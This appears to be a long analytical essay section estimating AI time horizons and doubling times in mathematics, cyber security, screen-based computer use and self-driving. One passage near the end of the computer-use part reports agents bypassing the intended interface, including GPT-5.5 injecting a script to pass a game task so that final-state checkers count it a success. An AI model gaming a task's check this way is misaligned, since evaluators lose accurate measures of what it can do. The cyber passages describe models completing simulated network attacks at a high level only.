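Project Euler is a public source of data on how long people take to solve mathematical problems. Its problems require both mathematical insight and programming, and each has a single numerical answer that the site checks automatically. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) fits the same kind of logistic curve as METR to 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations on 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026.

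The site records how long after publication each user first submitted the correct answer, so a user who starts a day late seems a day slower. To limit this, Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest times for each problem. These solvers are exceptionally quick, so the horizons are shorter than they would be if METR's contractors had done the problems.

Among models without special scaffolds, the longest 50% horizon rose 47-fold in 345 days, from 0.09 hours for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 4.28 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Those two models alone give a doubling time of 62 days. Holmes and Schmitt fitted a line through all seven models that set a new record and got a doubling time of about 75 days, or about 29-fold growth a year. They call it a descriptive statistic and warn against reading it as a law of progress.

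The recent horizons are also uncertain. For each of the three best models, only three or four of the 50 problems took the fastest people longer than the model's 50% horizon, and the 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours. The best models' 80% horizons, between 1 and 1.35 hours, rest on many more problems. They are about a quarter to a half as long as the 50% horizons, which implies a slope between 0.7 and 1.4. Success therefore falls faster with problem length on Project Euler than on METR's software tasks.

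Holmes and Schmitt also tried a simpler curve, in which the chance of success falls by the same proportion with each extra hour a task takes a human. This would fit a model with a constant chance of making an irrecoverable mistake. On this curve, the task length at which success falls to 50% rose 34-fold, from 0.12 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4.07 hours for GPT-5.4. That gives a doubling time of 68 days between the two models, only slightly longer than the 62 days from the other curve.

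Scaffolds had a bigger effect. GPT-5's horizon was 0.56 hours when it answered a single prompt and 1.44 hours in a scaffold that let it work through the problem in steps. For xAI's Grok 4 Fast, the horizon rose from 0.32 to 1.73 hours. At a doubling time of 75 days, those gains equal about three and six months of progress. The comparison isn't controlled, since the number of attempts and the tools also varied. Still, a series that included scaffolds only for the newest models would show much faster growth than one that left them out.

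Three features of the data could distort the doubling time:

- **The clock doesn't stop.** On a problem that takes many hours, the recorded time may include meals and sleep. That would make the hardest problems look longer than they are and growth look faster.
- **The problems were public.** GPT-5.4 came out ten months after the first of them, so it could have met some of them, or discussions of them, in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before all of them.
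- **Models attempted different sets.** Gemini 2.5 Pro's problems ended in November 2025, while GPT-5.4's ran until April 2026.

Holmes and Schmitt's main question was how much work models need as problems get harder. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed that a machine's search for a solution grows more rapidly with difficulty than a person's does. They tested this by fitting a power law to the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates, that each model used per correct answer:

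$$\text{tokens} = a \cdot t^{\,b}$$

Here *t* is the human time. An exponent *b* above 1 would support Gowers. In 20 of the 25 configurations that Holmes and Schmitt could fit, *b* was below 1. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so the model used only about 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that took people ten times longer. The result covers only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so it leaves out the hardest ones. One explanation they suggest is that models are particularly fast at the programming part of each problem. If so, horizons in purer mathematics could be shorter and grow at a different rate.

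Any such test stops yielding a growth rate once models solve nearly all of it. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, reached that point in September 2026. In a set of 50 equally long problems, with a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length, raising a score from 25 to 26 correct answers adds 0.13 doublings to the horizon, while raising it from 48 to 49 adds 1.2. At 50 out of 50 the log-odds are infinite, so the score shows only that the horizon is longer than the test can measure.

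A test near its ceiling can therefore make growth look faster or slower than it is. Just before models saturate the test, one lucky answer can look like months of progress. Afterwards, a much better model gets the same score as its predecessor, so growth seems to have stopped. If the answer key were wrong on one of 50 problems, a perfect model would score 49, and its estimated horizon would be finite only because of that error.

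### Cyber security

Estimates for cyber security vary more than those for mathematics, partly because more people have made them. Sean Peters estimated in 2025 that cyber horizons doubled about every 5 months. In 2026, Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated 8 months in November 2025 and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. At these rates, horizons grow between 2.3-fold and 5.9-fold a year.

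As with METR's software series, growth in Lyptus's cyber series looks much faster without the early models. Lyptus's doubling time is 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 6.5 and 2.9 months for METR's. On these numbers, cyber skills improve more slowly than general software skills.

AISI's results suggest that time horizons in software and cyber security are growing at nearly the same rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system, for example by reverse engineering a program. It reports 80% horizons and estimates that the 80% software horizon, calculated from METR's data, has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The horizons are also similar in length. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on cyber tasks. METR's old suite gave it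 a 50% horizon of 122 minutes, which is about 25 minutes at 80% with a slope of 0.6.

**Success threshold.** Measuring task horizons at 80% success instead of 50% changes the doubling time only if the slope of success rate against task length differs between older and newer models, as it seems to on OpenAI's internal tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both success rates, so its threshold is unlikely to explain why its estimates differ from others.

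AISI stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years. It notes that the limit understates what models can do, and that recent models gain the most from larger budgets. A fixed limit therefore probably makes growth look slower than it is. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 20 minutes with or without the limit, and a model released 15 months later has a horizon of 160 minutes without it. The doubling time is 5 months, but if the limit halves the newer model's horizon, the measured doubling time is 7.5 months. Giving newer models larger budgets than older ones would instead overstate growth, because some of the measured gain would come from the extra tokens.

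AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings for those. Errors in the times for long tasks affect the estimated doubling time most. AISI's February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time covers about 15 months, or 3.2 doublings. If the tasks near the newest models' horizons take half as long as AISI assumed, there were only 2.2 doublings, and the doubling time is nearly 7 months. If those tasks take twice as long, the doubling time is 3.6 months. That range includes Peters's estimate and Lyptus's figure for growth since 2024, so the three estimates for recent years don't really conflict.

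The small number of models adds more uncertainty. When AISI removed one model at a time from its February data, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model changes the estimate much. But the estimate had just fallen from 8 months to 4.7 in one quarter, and this check can't show how far future models will move it. AISI gives a starting date only for the later estimate, so the two may cover different periods, which could explain part of the drop.

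OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then did much better than even the 4.7-month rate predicted. AISI doesn't know whether this was a single jump or the start of faster growth, and it can't tell from its tasks. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can't use the suite to find where either model would start to fail. Without the limit, it can't calculate horizons for the strongest models.

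AISI's cyber ranges are harder tests that simulate attacks on small company networks after the attacker has gained access. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on the ranges, 40 times the limit on the shorter tasks, and performance would probably have kept improving with more. These results show that the models can sustain long attacks, at least on networks that nobody is defending, but two ranges are too few for AISI to fit a time horizon.

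Mathematics has the shortest doubling time of the three domains, but that estimate covers only seven models and a single year of unusually rapid progress. The estimates for software and cyber security overlap when they cover similar periods. Programs check nearly all the results in these series, except those from OpenAI's internal tasks, so comparing the series gives little evidence on whether ease of checking matters.

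| Domain | Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR, 50% horizon | 2019 to late 2025 | 6.5 months (196 days) |
| Software | METR, 50% horizon | 2023 to late 2025 | 4.3 months (131 days) |
| Software | METR, 50% horizon | 2024 to late 2025 | 2.9 months (89 days) |
| Software | METR's 80% horizon, as calculated by AISI | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | 4.0 to 4.2 months |
| Software | METR's updated tasks | To late 2026 | About 3.6 months, as reported |
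| OpenAI's internal research tasks | 50% horizon, from OpenAI's success rates | March to October 2026 | About 5 months |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks | 80% horizon, from OpenAI's success rates | March to October 2026 | About 19 months |
| Mathematics | Holmes and Schmitt, 50% horizon on Project Euler | March 2025 to March 2026 | 2.5 months (75 days) |
| Cyber security | Peters | To 2025 | About 5 months |
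| Cyber security | Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Cyber security | Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Cyber security | AISI, 50% and 80% horizons | To November 2025 | 8 months |
| Cyber security | AISI, 80% horizon | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |

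## Using a computer through its screen

People do much of their office work with a screen and mouse, which agents were slow to learn to use. In 2025 the task horizon for computer use was about 100 times shorter than for software, although scripts check the results in both domains. By mid-2026 agents had outperformed people on the benchmark behind that figure, but the best still failed about four in five tasks on its successor. The two results are compatible, and together they give a better estimate of the horizon than either alone.

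### What an agent does in OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks in ordinary programs, including a web browser, a spreadsheet, an email client and an image editor. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset to a saved state. Tasks often start in the middle of a job, with files open and windows arranged, because people tend to want help at that point.

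The agent gets an instruction and a picture of the screen. It replies with a short piece of code that clicks at specific pixel coordinates, types text or presses a key combination. The machine carries out the action and returns a new picture. This continues until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit (15 in the original experiments). Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for instance because they ask for a feature the program lacks, and an agent passes those only by recognising this.

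When the agent stops, a script inspects the computer's state. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks whether any remain in the browser. For a spreadsheet task, it compares the saved file with the expected one. The tasks vary so much that Xie and colleagues needed 134 checking functions, and writing and testing the check for a single task took about two hours.

A script can reject a valid solution that its writer didn't foresee. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 57 OSWorld runs that scripts had marked as failures and concluded that ten were wrongly marked. In eight, the agent had found an acceptable alternative. In the other two, the task was broken, such as a question about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. They reviewed only failures, so their work doesn't show how many passes were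 undeserved.

The computer science students who set the human score of 72.36% and the median time of 112 seconds had basic computer skills but hadn't used the software or seen the tasks. The best model in the 2024 paper scored 12.24%. The two-minute horizon for computer use in the spring of 2025 is based on a score of 42.5% by a system called UI-TARS-1.5, according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI.

### Why the horizon was so short

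When Kwa first noticed the gap, he guessed that models are good at taking in long inputs but bad at acting coherently over many steps. A reader replied that poor vision and mouse control were more likely causes. If misclicks are the main problem, agents should fail even on very short tasks, and better vision should help at every length. Kwa's explanation instead predicts that agents should find short tasks easy and long ones hard.

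The 2024 results suggest that agents had more trouble reading the screen than keeping track of a long task. Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed runs and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often next to a comment in the agent's code that described the right step. OpenAI's GPT-4V succeeded on only 17% of the tasks that people finish in under a minute, which leave little to keep track of. On 28 tasks where it had done fairly well, moving or shrinking the windows, or cluttering the screen with other programs, cut its success rate by more than 60%.

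Poor aim explained only some of the failures. GPT-4 scored 12.24% when it received a text list of the items on the screen and their positions instead of a picture, compared with 5.26% for GPT-4V working from pictures. Even with the coordinates of most buttons, GPT-4 failed seven tasks in eight. It often didn't know the software. Asked to reduce an image's brightness, one agent tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. On tasks that involved several programs, GPT-4 with the list succeeded 3% of the time and people 73%.

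The 75% figure also counts any failed run that contained a misclick, whether or not the misclick caused the failure. Dong and colleagues instead looked for the earliest decisive error in each of 122 genuine failures from five computer-use benchmarks, including 47 from OSWorld. Errors in carrying out actions, including clicks in the wrong place, accounted for only 13.9%, compared with 35.2% for bad planning and 39.3% for failure to check results. The most common single fault, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect, as when one agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page kept showing no results.

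The percentages make this evidence look stronger than it is. The two AI models that labelled the runs agreed only moderately on the causes of failure, although people reviewed every disagreement. Some of the clicks that did nothing may also have missed their targets, which would make them partly aiming errors. Still, the two analyses are consistent with agents learning to click accurately over time, with their remaining failures coming from planning and checking.

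### Past the human score

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 revision of the benchmark. Agents therefore passed the human score some time between spring 2025 and June 2026. Ho's forecast that the best score would exceed 85% by the end of 2025 seems to have been too optimistic, since the leading agents that Yuan and colleagues compared still scored between 79% and 83%.

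The comparison with people is rough. The students were new to the software and attempted the tasks before they were revised. They completed 85% of tasks of under a minute but only 50% of tasks of over three minutes, so the human score is a modest standard for the longer tasks. A skilled office worker would presumably do better. Most of the tasks stay within one program and have a single, self-contained goal.

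### OSWorld 2.0

Yuan and colleagues built the successor to test longer work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. They use desktop programs and 31 replica websites, including email, banking and team chat. In some tasks, new messages arrive and change the requirements while the agent is working. In others, the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

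One task is to claim travel expenses for a conference. The agent has to read the reimbursement policy for the right account codes, find receipts in the email inbox, match them to bank charges and look up the employee number in an old claim. In one run the agent took 493 steps and submitted the claim, but got some details wrong and left out several images from the attachments. It scored 0.76 out of 1.

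That run is a failure under full completion, which requires every checkpoint to be correct. Under partial credit it adds 0.76 to the average. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints each, so the two measures can be far apart:

| Model and setting | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5% | 49.3% |
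| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The three middle rows have almost the same partial credit, but their full-completion scores run from 13.0% to 18.5%, so a full-completion score can't be worked out from partial credit. The 72.6% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra is a partial-credit score, and the comparable earlier score is 54.8%. Comparing it with the full-completion score of 20.6% would make a gain of about a third look like a 3.5-fold increase. The share of tasks that Astra fully completed could be anything up to 72.6%.

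Even partial-credit scores are comparable only if the tests were run the same way. *OSWorld 2.0* allowed 500 steps per task and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge open-ended results, which make up 11.5% of the total score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the same tasks but let its agent run shell commands as well as use the mouse, whereas most of the official baselines rely on the screen alone. It also used Qwen 3.7-Plus as both the agent's model and the judge. Its scores therefore partly reflect the different tools and judge.

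On these longer tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that basic control of the screen was no longer the main obstacle. Agents forgot constraints in the instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing mistakes. They still had some problems with vision and timing. In a hotel booking task, a pop-up window kept moving between the screenshot and the click, so the agent clicked where the close button had been.

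Comparing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 gives a rough test of how much vision still matters. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, files or hidden interfaces instead of the screen in 71% of tasks, compared with 14% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 misread the screen in 20% of its runs and Opus 4.7 did so in 46%, yet each fully completed 13 to 14% of the tasks. If poor vision were still the main limit, GPT-5.5 should have done better. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the models differ in other ways and Yuan and colleagues analysed only one run of each task per model.

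### A task horizon for 2026

Yuan and colleagues published human times, so it is possible to estimate a horizon. Two annotators gave a range for each task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and Yuan and colleagues combined the midpoints. They then reported full completion for groups of tasks of similar length:

| Human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 min | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
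| 45 to 90 min | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 min | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 min | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 163 to 360 min | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No model comes near a 50% success rate in any group, so every model's 50% horizon is shorter than most of the tasks. If tasks in the shortest group take about 25 minutes and tasks in each other group take the geometric midpoint of its range, METR's curve gives GPT-5.5 a slope of about 0.6 and a 50% horizon of about 8 minutes. Assuming 20 minutes for the shortest group instead lowers the horizon to about 5 minutes, and assuming 35 minutes raises it to about 14.

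The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is firmer because the model has a score on both benchmarks, one above 50% and one below. It scored 83.5% on tasks that take people about 2.5 minutes (corrected for people who fail) and 20.6% on tasks that take about 96 minutes. Its log-odds of success fall from 1.62 to −1.35 over 5.2 doublings of task length, a slope of 0.57 per doubling. The line between the two points crosses 50% at about 18 minutes.

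This calculation treats all the tasks in a benchmark as equally long. It also assumes that one curve fits both benchmarks and that the human times are comparable, although the people in the first study were students new to the software and the times in the second are estimates for a skilled user. If the long tasks take twice as long as the annotators estimated, the horizon is 27 minutes, and if they take half as long, it is 13 minutes. Errors in the checking scripts matter less. If 17.5% of Opus 4.8's failures on the short tasks were wrongly marked, as in Dong and colleagues' sample, the horizon would be about 21 minutes.

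Another weakness is that short tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are harder for agents than their length suggests. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard, by thresholds based on average partial credit. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the link between human time and success in software carries over only partly to computer use. But the slope of 0.57 is close to the 0.6 typical of METR's software results, so success doesn't seem to fall faster with length in computer use than in software, although agents reach any given success rate on shorter tasks. The similar slopes count against the idea that agents lose track of a task unusually quickly when they work through a screen.

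Applying the same slope to earlier scores gives a rough history of the horizon.

| Date | Best OSWorld score | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.2% | 14 seconds |
| Spring 2025 | 42.5% | 106 seconds |
| June 2026 | 83.5% (revised edition) | 18 minutes |

The horizon doubled about 6.3 times in 26 months, or about once every 4 months. This matches METR's median across nine benchmarks in 2025 and is close to the recent rates for software. The 2024 figure is the least certain. GPT-4V's success rates on short, medium and long tasks suggest a flatter slope of about 0.4 for that generation of models, which would put the 2024 horizon at about 5 seconds and the doubling time at a little over 3 months. But the 15-step limit may have lowered the 2024 scores, since recent agents take about 30 steps on a typical OSWorld task. Higher 2024 scores would mean slower growth since then.

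Time horizons in computer use have therefore grown about as fast as those in software, but they haven't caught up. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in software, 40 times the 18-minute horizon for Opus 4.8 in computer use. The gap for Opus 4.8 is probably wider, since it is newer than Opus 4.6. At 4 months per doubling, a horizon takes nearly two years to grow 40-fold.

Some of that growth may come from agents' skill at software. Yuan and colleagues found that agents bypassed the visible interface in 72 of the 216 runs they examined for this behaviour, for example by changing system settings or closing programs by force. In a task built around the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting a script that read the game's pixels and sent the key presses itself. An automatic checker that looks only at the final state would count that as a success,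 so computer-use scores can rise even if agents get no better at seeing a screen or using a mouse.

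## Driving and robots

Human working time is easy to establish for driving, because an hour of driving takes a person an hour. In the 2025 comparison, Kwa treated an hour of driving as the task and a disengagement, when the driver takes over, as the failure. He found slow growth, about 6-fold in three years, but the data come from one company's cars and the result may not hold for driving in general. Since 2025, researchers have published many success rates for robots that handle objects, but there is no usable series of task horizons for them.

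### From time between failures to a horizon

Suppose a self-driving system needs a takeover once an hour on average, and a takeover is equally likely in every minute. If *M* is the mean time between failures, the chance of driving for a time *t* without a takeover is e^(−*t*/*M*). The 50% horizon is the time at which that chance falls to one half:

$$e^{-h/M} = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = M \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,M$$

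A mean of 60 minutes therefore gives a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. The horizon is shorter because a few very long drives without a takeover raise the mean.

In this model, every horizon is a fixed multiple of *M*, so the doubling time is the same at any success rate and can be calculated without estimating the slope. The calculation does require counting failures by the same definition each year.

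A long driving horizon also differs from a long software horizon, because 40 hours of driving is usually made up of many separate trips rather than one piece of work. A system with a 40-hour driving horizon needs a takeover on just under 1% of half-hour trips.

### Failure rates that change during a task

The same model can describe software agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure in each minute of human working time fitted METR's results about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon at any success rate *p* is:

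$$h_p = h \cdot \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

Under the model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference from 0.32 within the noise. He suggested that long tasks consist of many steps and that agents recover badly from mistakes, so failing one step makes them fail the whole task. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts: METR's contractors, whose 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, should have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks but succeeded on more than 20%.

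Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant rate by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{k}}$$

Here *S* is the chance of success, *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. In February 2026, Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate. Hamilton's curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for another seven, so the data don't settle which is right. The curves differ greatly at high success rates, where Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's.

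Neither curve can show what happens inside a task, because each combines tasks of differing difficulty. Suppose half of an owner's driving is in cities, with a takeover every hour on average, and half is on highways, with one every ten hours. About 86% of the drives that last two hours without a takeover are highway drives, so the failure rate seems to fall as drives get longer, even though both rates are constant. The mixture also makes the horizon estimate too low. Takeovers occur every 109 minutes on average across all the driving, which gives a horizon of 76 minutes by the formula, but half of the drives would actually last at least 108 minutes without a takeover.

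Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same problem affects METR's curves at their usual slopes. Repeated runs of the same task give better evidence. If the failure rate stays constant or falls during a task, the horizon for succeeding twice in a row should be at most half the ordinary horizon. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, it was more than half, which suggests that the failure rate rises. In the newer data, the result depends on the human times, and the effect was no longer clear for any leading model when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The test also assumes that runs are independent, and a positive result could instead mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time does.

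The driving horizon depends on whether the failure rate rises or falls during each drive. With a mean of 60 minutes between takeovers, a constant failure rate would give a horizon of 42 minutes. A falling rate with *k* = 0.6 would give 22 minutes, and a rising rate with *k* = 1.5 would give 52. The doubling time would be unaffected as long as *k* stayed the same over the years, and Ord notes that *k* has changed little in software.

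### What Tesla owners record

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires a driver who watches the road. The company tracks miles between disengagements but doesn't publish them, so outsiders rely on drives that owners report to the FSD Community Tracker. Electrek (2025) reported in February that version 13 of the software went 489 miles between necessary disengagements, up from 183 for version 12.5. At 30 mph, those are horizons of about 16 and 6 hours. Tesla had promised a 5- to 6-fold improvement, but the data showed 2.7-fold.

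The tracker had only about 16,000 miles on version 13, so the figure of 489 miles rests on about 33 takeovers, and chance alone could have produced anything from about 350 to 700 miles. The highway figure had fallen from 723 miles to 624 as the data doubled. According to a later Electrek article, the tracker had 40,000 miles for one version, while Tesla claimed 4.5 billion miles in total.

Owners choose where to use the system, and highways are much easier than city streets. Fortune (2025) reported 40 miles between critical interventions in the city, up from 21. That gives a horizon of 55 minutes, which is much closer to the software horizon of the time than the overall driving horizon of 11 hours. City driving had improved 1.9-fold, compared with 2.7-fold overall. The city figure of 40 miles and the overall figure of 489 are compatible only if about 98% of the recorded miles were on highways,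 so they probably come from different samples or definitions.

**Software versions.** For highway driving, version 12.5 used rules written by programmers until late September 2024, when it switched to a neural network. According to Fortune, the improvement in highway driving looks much less dramatic if the comparison starts after that change.

**Drivers' judgement.** The tracker counts a disengagement as critical if the driver acts for safety, for example to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane is non-critical. A nervous driver may brake where a relaxed one waits, so the count also depends on who reports. Owners may also become more relaxed as they get used to the system, which would lower the count even if the system had not improved.

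Takeover rates can differ widely between drivers. The Turkish news report *Tesla FSD v14.2 ile 32 bin kilometrelik müdahalesiz sürüş rekoru* describes one owner's claim to have driven about 20,000 miles on version 14.2 without touching the wheel or brake. If the system had needed a takeover every 500 miles for every driver on every road, the chance of this would have been about e^(−40), effectively zero. His roads, his tolerance or both must have been unusual. Critics also worry that the car's counter of miles without a takeover encourages drivers to delay stepping in, because doing so resets it.

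The largest swing in the data came after the 2025 comparison. Roth reports in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, on a personal blog, that miles between critical disengagements rose about 20-fold with version 14.1, fell almost to version 13's level with 14.2, and stayed low with 14.3. A 20-fold rise is 4.3 doublings, so a doubling time calculated at the peak would have been under four months, as short as the doubling time for software. By May 2026 the same tracker showed almost no growth since early 2025.

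### Waymo and the 17,000-mile claim

A reader of Kwa's thread objected that a task horizon should be based on the best system available, and that Tesla's wasn't the best. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only in limited areas it has mapped in detail. Kwa wanted to use Waymo's data, but they seemed to begin only in September 2024 and covered crashes and injuries rather than disengagements.

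Kwa had seen claims that Waymo's cars drove 17,000 miles per disengagement. At 30 mph that is 567 hours, which gives a 50% horizon of about 390 hours, or nearly ten full-time working weeks. He didn't believe the figure without a precise definition of what it counted, since it might include only takeovers by test drivers, or only those that prevented a crash. If the claim were true, Waymo's horizon would be 35 times as long as that of Tesla's version 13, a gap of about five doublings. Using Tesla's data for the early years and Waymo's for the later ones would therefore create a 35-fold jump caused by the change of company.

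Crash data can't replace the missing disengagement data. Drivers usually take over to prevent a crash, but nobody knows how many takeovers actually prevented one. Cars with nobody at the wheel have no driver takeovers to count. Some failures also don't cause a collision. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found no Phoenix crashes related to freeway construction in the federal records. Conversely, a crash doesn't necessarily mean the car failed. The one death in those records followed a crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car.

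The word "crash" covers very different events. Federal rules count any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 such Waymo crashes in six months, or roughly 8 per million miles at about 50 million miles a quarter. Injury crashes are much rarer, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The table applies the constant-rate formula to each kind of failure.

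| Failure counted | Miles between failures | 50% horizon at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla version 13, critical takeover in cities | 40 | 55 minutes |
| Tesla version 13, necessary takeover on all roads | 489 | 11 hours |
| Waymo, disengagement as claimed | 17,000 | 390 hours |
| Waymo, any contact | About 125,000 | 2,900 hours |
| Human drivers, crash with an injury | 265,000 | 6,100 hours |
| Waymo, crash with an injury | 1.5 million | 34,500 hours |

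The three Waymo horizons differ by a factor of nearly 90, or more than six doublings, without any change in the cars.

### Whether driving is still slow in late 2026

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The data covered about 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June. The comparison depends on Waymo's estimate of human crash rates. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company uses police reports and applies a 32% correction for injury crashes, because drivers don't report every minor collision.

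The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar result. It compared 50 million Waymo miles driven between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, and Clubic reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

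Waymo's advantage in injury crashes was thus about the same in both analyses. This is good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers, but it doesn't show that their horizon is growing. Waymo's cumulative injury rate also responds slowly to change, because the latest quarter supplied only 50 million of the 271 million miles. If the injury rate had halved in that quarter, the cumulative rate would have fallen by only about 9%. Measuring a doubling time would require separate rates for each period on comparable roads. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports a record 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, but ridership can grow without the failure rate falling.

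Tesla's collision reports measure the system and its supervising driver together. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the company's latest figures for North America, which show 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles over twelve months, or one every 6 million miles. Tesla estimates one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver and one every 2 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. If owners still take over about every 489 miles, there are roughly 12,000 takeovers for each major collision. A small change in driver alertness could therefore change the collision rate even if the software stayed the same.

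People also disagree about the direction of Tesla's trend. In *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, Tesla claims year-over-year improvement on non-highway roads. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter writer critical of the company, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that miles per collision have fallen. City miles rose from 36% to 42% of the total, but if city driving has two to three times as many collisions per mile, that shift would raise the overall collision rate by only 4 to 7%.

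Federal records can't settle the dispute. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted a record 236 crashes with Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. But Tesla's fleet is growing, and Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* notes that the company redacts nearly all its crash descriptions and publishes no mileage that outsiders can audit. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a crash rate or tell which of the two driver-assistance systems was in use.

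Tesla's robotaxis in Austin give a less supervised measure, though they carried a safety monitor for nearly all their early miles. Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026) reports 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles up to mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. That rate looks four times as high as Tesla's estimate for human drivers, one minor collision every 229,000 miles, but the federal count includes contacts that a person might never report.

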